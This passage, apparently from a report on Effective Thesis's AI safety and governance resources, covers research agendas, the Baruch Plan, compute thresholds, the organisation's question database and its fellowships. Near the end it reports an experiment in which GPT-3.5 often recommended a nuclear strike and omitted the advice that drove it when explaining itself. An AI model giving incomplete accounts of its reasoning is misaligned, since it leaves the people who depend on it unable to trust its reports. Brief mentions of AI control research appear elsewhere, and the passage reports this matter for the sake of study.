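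Siegmann (2023) published a preliminary agenda in *Economics and AI Risk* three months before the page's update. She argued that AI, like nuclear technology, has both peaceful and harmful uses, but that it is harder to keep from bad actors because many profit-seeking companies develop it and models are easy to copy. She also raised the good objection that people can do harm as well as good, and that this doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the labour market.

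Effective Thesis took from Siegmann the question of when society should ban certain types of AI, which is far too big for a thesis. The page leaves out the economic models she had listed alongside it, including one by Acemoglu and Lensman of how to slow the adoption of a technology while people are still learning how dangerous it is. Changing one assumption in that model would be a realistic project.

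The other eight agendas are lists, mostly from effective altruists and organisations close to them. Five are by Holden Karnofsky, Richard Ngo, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and the Effective Altruism Psychology Lab. Two are by AI Impacts, where Korzekwa worked, and one is by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The table has one question for each of five disciplines.

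| Discipline | Question, in paraphrase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Can economists restate fears about influence-seeking AI as principal-agent problems? | Ngo |
| History | What can the failure of the Baruch Plan teach people who want international control of AI? | Dafoe |
| Law | Will EU rules on AI spread, or will countries compete to have the lowest safety standards? | Winter and colleagues |
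| Political science | How might AI change the balance of power among states, companies and armed groups? | Center for a New American Security |
| Psychology | How worried are AI researchers about uncontrolled AI, and do other people differ? | Effective Altruism Psychology Lab |

The sorting is fairly loose. The psychology question, for example, also appears word for word under sociology. The sorting helps students see that their subject can contribute, but a political science student who picks the question in the table still has to do nearly all the narrowing.

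Effective Thesis recommended starting with an online curriculum, the governance track of the AI Safety Fundamentals course. It also suggested Dafoe's guide to the global politics of AI and a reading list by Ashwin Acharya. The main agenda, two of the recommended talks, a podcast interview and an essay on how governance research has an impact also come from Dafoe, so a student who relied on the page would learn the field largely as he saw it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, is better for finding out whether someone has already answered a question, though by its author's estimate it covers at most about 70% of the research.

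### From the Baruch Plan to a thesis question

The history question in the table needs a lot of narrowing. Dafoe wanted to know whether great powers would ever give an international body enough power to prevent an AI arms race, and he described four kinds of body. The weakest would only set safety standards. The next would also check compliance and authorise countries to punish violations, and the third would enforce the rules itself. The most powerful would control the dangerous technology and have a monopoly on it. Effective Thesis replaced all four with an ellipsis, although choosing one would be an obvious first step in narrowing the question.

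The idea of a monopoly dates from 1946. In March a group of American experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They did not think inspections alone would work. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It included swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would have given up their bombs only at the end.

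The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first and called for all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They concluded that the failure had so many causes that better policymaking probably would not have prevented it. One cause was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

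Another reason was that an agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating but no more than the inspected country will accept, and in 1946 probably no level of inspection met both conditions. Many American officials also wanted to keep their monopoly, and Stalin was determined to build a bomb.

A single case can prove only so much, and one large shock could have changed the outcome of this one, so Zaidi and Dafoe looked mainly at how officials formed their beliefs and strategies. They also listed ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies develop it, it is harder to monitor, its military value has no obvious ceiling, and there may be no equivalent of Hiroshima before governments try to control it. Most of these differences make control of AI look harder. But if Stalin would have rejected any plan, the episode is weak evidence about governments that both want a deal.

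People still disagree about when the chance of a central authority ended. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay from June 2026, negotiations continued until the Soviet bomb test of 1949 effectively ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe put the end much earlier, finding that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The date matters to anyone using the case to estimate how long governments have to agree on a new technology.

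A student could narrow the question by studying only the order of the steps. American officials produced several plans in quick succession. Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945 began with sharing scientific information, and a State Department plan in December allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The thesis question could be "Why did the first step in American plans change from sharing science in November 1945 to surveying Soviet resources in June 1946?"

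The change has at least two plausible explanations. If fear of the Soviet Union caused it, officials should have connected it to events such as the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946. If domestic politics caused it, it should have started with Baruch, whom President Truman appointed in March largely because Congress would accept him, or with the friends Baruch chose as advisers. Finding the survey in a draft from before his appointment would be strong evidence against the second explanation.

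The research is feasible because the State Department has published many of the relevant documents. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of why the plan failed, would be a useful secondary source. Zaidi and Dafoe found much less historical work on the Soviet side, so a question about American officials is safer than one about Stalin. The student could apply the answer to AI in a final chapter. An agreement that began with every country declaring where its AI chips are would raise the same problem, since some countries would have to reveal their secrets before getting anything in return. Students who prefer a different case can find others in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

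### The compute threshold in 2026

Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier models. As training gets more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so the page's two definitions, one based on capability and the other on compute, increasingly cover different models.

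Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the three years after the order, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would now take

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³

This is only a rough illustration, since the rate is uncertain and probably varies between capabilities. But even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

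A fixed threshold also covers too many models as training budgets grow. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, concluded that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold, but raising it would exempt more of the efficient models.

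*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should examine more closely, and adding other measures over time. This is sensible but doesn't help much if the leading models never reach the compute threshold. A good thesis question now would be what regulators should measure instead, such as a company's total research compute or its models' results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

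### Overtaken and open questions

Some of the questions now have answers. 80,000 Hours asked how likely AI is to find vulnerabilities in computer systems cheaply and with more skill than humans. AI systems have since found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so students no longer need to ask whether they can. The second half of the question, what governments and others can do to limit the harm, is still open and has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours also asked what would happen if AI could produce language and images to persuade particular groups, which researchers can now test with experiments.

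Economists have taken up Ngo's question about principal-agent problems, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares specifying an AI system's rewards to writing a contract. No contract covers every situation, so the designer can't be sure what the system is really optimising. The UK AI Security Institute now has a research agenda for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, on incentives that would lead strategic AI systems to good outcomes. The general comparison is no longer new, so a student would do better to start from a particular model or remedy.

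The law question is easier to study now that the EU has passed the AI Act. A student can compare later laws in other countries with the Act's text and look for borrowing.

International control of AI remains an open question, and the prospects look worse than they did in 2018, when Dafoe counted the relatively cooperative relationship between China and the West as a reason for hope. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips.

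### Newer lists

Anderljung and Moritz von Knebel compiled a much longer list in 2024, with 78 questions according to the summary *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*. The questions include whether governments might nationalise AI, who will get the economic value it produces, how to protect whistleblowers, and how to use compute thresholds in regulation. These are closer to decisions that companies and governments now face than the 2021 ideas about mind-reading technology or the history of nanotechnology. The older collection is still useful for its suggestions on sources and methods, and Effective Thesis later reused some of it in its question database.

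Students with technical training can try *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues including Heim and Anderljung. Economists can compare Siegmann's agenda with *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, which goes well beyond safety to cover growth, income distribution and human well-being, and also discusses research methods.

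Barnard and Robertson's list in *AI governance and strategy* would probably help a master's student most. For most topics, they explained why the work might matter, described earlier research and suggested a few questions, many of them empirical. One question is how much voluntary standards have reduced accidents in other industries, which they thought nobody had estimated statistically. Another is how to stop companies from gaming safety tests, with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a case study.

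Barnard and Robertson were also more sceptical of treaties than Effective Thesis was. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, but they pointed out that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. The countries that did join may mostly have been ones that would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway.

Barnard and Robertson admitted that neither had held a job in AI governance and that they knew little about EU policy, so students should check their questions with a specialist. Their list is also becoming outdated, since the question about the US Department of Homeland Security is based on Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

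## Question database, site changes and student programmes, 2024–2026

Effective Thesis returned to individual questions in 2024, six years after Janku and Kulveit had given up on their topic list. It was much smaller by then. Janku, director for six years according to Effective Thesis' *Meet our team*, had handed over to Joel Christoph in July 2023. In Effective Thesis' *To match the highest-potential research questions with the students and researchers*, a funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, Christoph wrote that a lack of money had cut the staff from the equivalent of 5.5 full-time people to 1.75 and that it had funding until late 2024.

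Christoph wanted to build a public database of the most important research questions in every discipline, with a "rigorous, peer-review process" to check them. He estimated a 95% chance of reaching significant milestones within a year, though these were fairly modest: a framework, a first collection of questions and some partnerships.

One commenter asked how the project differed from what Effective Thesis had offered before. Another called the section on how Christoph would spend the money "rather generic", and his reply largely repeated that section. Manifund lists five trades for the project, worth $500 in total.

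### The 2024 question database

Effective Thesis published the AI question database as a 93-row table dated 20 August 2024. One row is a notice that the table is a prototype under development, and three are blank, which leaves 89 questions. Of these, 86 are labelled "AI Governance" and 15 are labelled "AI Technical"; 12 have both labels.

Only three entries are purely technical, and they are documents rather than questions: a paper on 18 foundational challenges in making language models safe, a review of the whole field, and Nanda's list of 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda had stopped recommending a month earlier.

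The contributors include Elizabeth Seger on open-source AI, Ben Bucknall on audits, Ben Harack on international relations, Lewis Hammond on AI agents, and the Institute for Law & AI. But most of the questions come from older documents, and they vary widely in how much help they offer.

| Contributor | Questions | Description |
|---|---|---|
| "See authors" | 34 | None |
| Anderljung and Carlier's collection of 2021 | 27 | Background, often with methods or sources |
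| Anderljung, on regulating frontier AI | 13 | "See paper" for 12, half a sentence for the other |
| Institute for Law & AI | 5 | The same paragraph five times |
| Hammond | 4 | An explanation of each problem |
| Seger | 3 | An explanation of two, one line on the third |
| Bucknall and Harack | 1 each | An explanation of the problem |
| Nanda | 1 | None |

Only 36 of the 89 questions have a description of their own subject, and some of those share it with neighbouring questions. Effective Thesis split each idea from 2021 into several rows. One idea, about how AI companies have governed themselves, fills five rows, and a student who opened the row headed "Lessons" would need the other four to make sense of it.

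Many of the 34 questions without a description are just the titles of existing papers, such as "Will We Run Out of ML Data?" Another, "How can we Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models?", is a paper title with "How can we" added to the front. A beginner could easily mistake these for questions that nobody has studied.

The table has columns for academic discipline, funding, degree level, location, certificates and research support. Every question is marked as suitable for undergraduates, master's students and PhD students, although bachelor's and doctoral students need different questions. The funding entry is always "Possibly, please contact us", and the discipline column mostly lists topics such as "Compute governance". Two questions have specific requirements. One on China's nuclear deterrent may need someone who reads Chinese, and one on synthetic biology would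 suit someone who knows some biology.

### From Bucknall's proposal to a thesis question

The best rows give students something that the profiles lack. Bucknall, for example, had written a report on giving researchers structured access, which means letting outsiders study an AI model in more depth than an ordinary user can, without handing them a copy. Many readers had asked him what the report implied for evaluations and audits, so he proposed a follow-up on those. He expected some overlap but thought audits raised some issues of their own.

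This gives a student a named researcher who wants the work done, a finished report to build on, and evidence that people would read the result. A student who started from the governance profile would learn that auditing is one possible point of intervention, but would have to find the researcher, the report and the evidence alone.

It is still too broad to be a thesis question. One way to narrow it is to ask how an auditor differs from a researcher. A developer may have good reason to hope that an audit finds nothing, so an auditor has to worry about whether the model under test is the one the public uses. Another row in the database distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which suggests a method. With black-box access an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, with white-box access the auditor can inspect its internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between.

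A student could take a few published safety evaluations, list their main conclusions, and work out the minimum access needed to support each one. The thesis question might be "Which conclusions in published AI safety evaluations would an auditor need more than black-box access to check?" A law student could then ask whether any existing law would entitle an auditor to that additional access.

Hammond's question about liability needs less work. He asked which developers should pay when several AI systems interact and cause harm that no single system caused. He also applied the question to a single system, where one company may supply the training data and another may build the model. A student could limit it to one country's product liability law and one type of accident. The question has become more practical since 2024, because AI agents now do a great deal of work for people.

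Harack asked whether theories of rational choice or of actual human behaviour better explain what people believe about AI. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. A purely self-interested player should accept any offer above zero, but real people often refuse low ones. If leaders see a deal on AI risk as this kind of game, they might reject terms that would leave their country better off. A psychology student could test a version of this with ordinary participants, though heads of government might not behave the same way.

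Other questions soon became outdated. Seger suggested exploring a US government request for comments on openly available models, which came out of Biden's executive order. Trump revoked that order five months after Seger's suggestion.

### "Vetted for Impact"

Effective Thesis' *Thesis Questions*, the page that introduced the database, said under the heading "Vetted for Impact" that "All questions have been evaluated for their potential to create positive change". But the same page described the databases as beta versions and still had placeholders, such as "[Submit a Question Button]" and "[Large CTA Button: "Explore Questions Now"]", where the buttons should have been.

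Effective Thesis told students that clicking on a question would show them potential methods, related questions and the likely impact of the research, but the AI table has no columns for these. There is also no record of who vetted the questions or what they rejected. Some contributors are experts, which is a kind of vetting, but it can't cover rows that consist of a paper's title.

The featured AI question was how to design systems that reliably act according to human values even as they become more capable. Effective Thesis rated its impact "Extremely High" and listed it as PhD level. This is the alignment problem itself, which thousands of people are working on, and it doesn't appear in the AI database.

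### Later copies of the profiles

The Effective Thesis website, including its AI profiles, moved to a new design in this period. The human-aligned AI profile kept its date of 24 January 2023. A later copy of the profile still opens by addressing students of computer science, mathematics, philosophy and psychology, but its text lacks the questions for them. It is unclear whether Effective Thesis cut the questions or put them in a menu that opens on a click. A menu would explain why the opening still mentions the disciplines.

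The governance profile exists in three versions, all dated 8 November 2023. The original includes questions grouped by discipline. A version in Effective Thesis's articles section has the concepts and reading lists but not the questions. The third version, from 2026, is shorter still. It lacks the reading lists, the passage on international coordination and the Bletchley Declaration, and the definition of frontier AI by capability, although the next definition still begins with "Alternatively". Most of the missing passages were full of links, so a copying error is more likely to have removed them than an editor.

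Nanda's profile also kept its original date, the miscounted "25 head circuit" and the recommendation of his 200 problems. One paragraph now appears twice.

None of this suggests that an expert reviewed the AI profiles again after 2023. Someone who knows the field could check a reading list in an afternoon, but Effective Thesis had a staff of only 1.75 and had to prioritise, so it worked on the question database instead.

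### A pause in coaching

The shortage of staff also stopped the coaching. Effective Thesis cited "funding constraints" on one page and "capacity constraints" on another, *Get support*. With so few staff, both were probably true. Students could join a waiting list, according to *Apply for coaching*, or use an "AI Thesis Mentor", a chatbot that required a paid ChatGPT subscription.

Effective Thesis gave students a list of outside coaches, including a specialist in materials science and an adviser on admission to British universities. For students interested in AI, the most useful entry was AI Safety Quest, which offered free advice calls.

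*Get support* also sent students to the question database. This brought back the 2018 problem of newcomers choosing from a list. Students could still write to Effective Thesis or ask in its online community, but they had no coach to talk them through the choice.

### The Accelerator and the fellowships

Christoph left in August 2024, and Hana McMahon-Cole took over. Christine Tan is now executive director. Effective Thesis' *Our mission* lists five other staff, at least four of whom were previously students or fellows in its programmes. Janku is still on the board. Two of the five board members work at organisations concerned with AI policy.

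In 2025 Effective Thesis launched a four-week Generalist Fellowship for students still choosing between topics and a three-month Specialist Fellowship for those who wanted to work on a specific project with an outside mentor. It now offers undecided students an eight-week Accelerator and calls the specialist programme the Fellowship. It has also brought back individual advice. *Make your thesis matter* offers calls with staff and, where relevant, introductions to experts.

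Accelerator participants compare several research directions, write a "theory of change" explaining how their thesis would improve the world, and finish with a thesis proposal. Effective Thesis asks for three to eight hours a week, including a 90-minute group discussion. Staff lead some groups online, and student volunteers called Campus Directors lead others, usually with four to six members. Shafira Noh, who was writing a master's thesis on compute governance in Southeast Asia, led a group on AI safety in that region.

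The Accelerator spends eight weeks on a decision that students once got an online call to help with. The longer format seems better suited to how hard the decision is, and students may benefit from discussing each other's plans. But the Campus Directors are mostly students themselves, so although they can help somebody think clearly about a proposal, most won't know whether a question in interpretability is already out of date.

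The Fellowship addresses this by starting with a question that somebody else wants answered. Students apply for a specific project and complete a test task. Staff interview the promising applicants, and the mentor makes the final choice. Fellows then work up to ten hours a week for two or three months, usually unpaid. This comes to about 70 to 130 hours, whereas Effective Thesis estimates that a bachelor's or master's thesis takes 300 to 600. Fellows who want to produce a whole thesis will need to do most of the work outside the programme, although some have worked with their mentors for more than six months.

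The first AI mentors came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Institute for Progress (an American think tank) and Uppsala University. Effective Thesis advertised six projects in all that summer. The AI topics were the coordination of nuclear and AI risks, the geopolitics of AI governance, and semiconductor regulation.

### AI projects among the fellows

Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* lists 45 past and present fellows, at least 16 of whom have projects on AI. Most of these projects are on governance, economics or the effects of AI on society, and three are on compute governance.

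Risa Koyanagi's project is on "risk-weighted compute permit markets", which resemble markets in pollution permits. A developer would need permits for the computing power it uses, and presumably more for riskier uses. Unlike a fixed threshold, this would give developers a reason to limit risk at every scale. The hard part is choosing the weights, because a regulator would have to judge a model's risk before the developer trains it.

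Joseph Getto worked with Sophia Hatz at Uppsala to study whether the language of the prompt changes how far language models escalate in nuclear war games. This is a very good size for a student project because the student can keep the crisis the same, translate the instructions, run each version many times and compare the results. A difference would matter to any government that uses these models for military advice, and finding no difference would also be useful.

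Two of the projects are clearly technical. Vaidehi Bulusu is using mechanistic interpretability to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated training data. Maria Magdalena Sanchez del Rio Aufrere de la Preugne is working on AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Her project concerns systems that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The 2023 profiles covered neither topic, so for technical students the Fellowship is now considerably more up to date than the reading lists.

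The Fellowship also avoids several of the faults that ended the topic list in 2018. Each question comes with a mentor, so the student doesn't have to find an adviser who understands it. The test task and interviews should catch projects that are too hard for the applicant. The partner has committed some time, which is better evidence that it wants the answer than a brief mention in an email.

Janku and Kulveit found that their list over-represented the organisations with time to reply, and the Fellowship has a similar fault because it depends on which partners have time to supervise. At least two fellows have worked on the economic impact of AI with the same mentor, and two on the welfare of sturgeon in caviar production. These topics are reasonable, but the choice of topics reflects who was available at least as much as what matters most. The need for supervision also means that six projects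 can take only a few students, far fewer than the thousands of people who can read a list.

### Questions written with Claude

In 2026 Effective Thesis added a prototype database to its *Resource Library*. Staff compiled it from their earlier databases, outside research agendas and "AI-assisted synthesis using Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Students can now filter by discipline, which they could not usefully do in 2024.

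The staff also developed a prototype question generator with Claude. The generator takes a minute or two to suggest questions. Effective Thesis recommends it as a creative starting point and tells students to refine the results with their own judgement.

A commenter on Christoph's funding pitch had suggested something similar, using language models to read papers instead of collecting questions by hand. This makes sense for a tiny organisation because it could keep a database current far more cheaply than human editors. But Effective Thesis has never been short of questions for long. Since 2018 it has struggled to help students tell which questions are important, unanswered and possible to finish, and a generator gives them more questions to judge.

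### Later totals and one finished thesis

Effective Thesis last gave a figure for theses in late 2024. *How would your project use extra funding?* (Tremlett, 2024) invited organisations to make their case to donors on the EA Forum. Christoph replied on behalf of Effective Thesis that more than 500 students had received individual guidance and that its resources and coaching had influenced at least 200 theses. He didn't say how the theses were counted or how much influence was needed for one to count. The figure of 200 is plausible if an introduction or a useful reading is enough, but hard to believe if the student had to choose a different topic as a result.

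The other totals have been inconsistent. Christoph said on Manifund that more than 2,000 students had received one-to-one coaching. Effective Thesis' *Our Mission* later gave 2,000 as the number of students supported across all services and 500 as the number coached, so he had probably mixed the two up. Effective Thesis' success stories page claimed that its students' research had been "implemented" in more than 30 countries. Two versions of its mission page used weaker, more believable wording, one saying the research had been "disseminated" in more than 30 countries and the other only "30+ countries reached".

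Individual theses are better evidence than these totals. Effective Thesis's *Success Stories* features Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command and control. Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own reading of the evidence.

Burga showed 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some had no AI advice. Others saw risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system, but Burga had written them for the experiment. In one group the system did well in the first four crises, and in another it made one obvious mistake. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the system's assessment gave a 67%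 chance of an attack and recommended a strike.

Of the people whose system had always been reliable, 31.4% (11 of 35) launched, compared with 8.8% (3 of 34) of those without AI advice and 9.1% (4 of 44) of those who had seen the system fail. This suggests that letting operators see a system fail in training could protect against blind trust. However, the main result, the gap between the first two groups, depends on a difference of eight people. Burga also pointed out that no group received human advice, so participants might have trusted a confident human expert just as much.

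He ran the same test on two language models, ten times per condition. In the final crisis, neither model launched without advice. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice when explaining its decision. Both models are now old, but a student could repeat the experiment with current ones and add the missing group.

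This is an impressive undergraduate thesis, and Effective Thesis said it was proud to have supported it. Burga thanked the organisation for connecting him with experts in nuclear security. Herbert Lin, a professor he thanked separately, suggested that he study human trust in AI. Neither Burga nor the three students quoted on *Apply for coaching* mention a profile, an agenda or a list of questions. The students credit Effective Thesis with introductions to experts, a broader view of possible topics, and advice that helped one of them win a scholarship.
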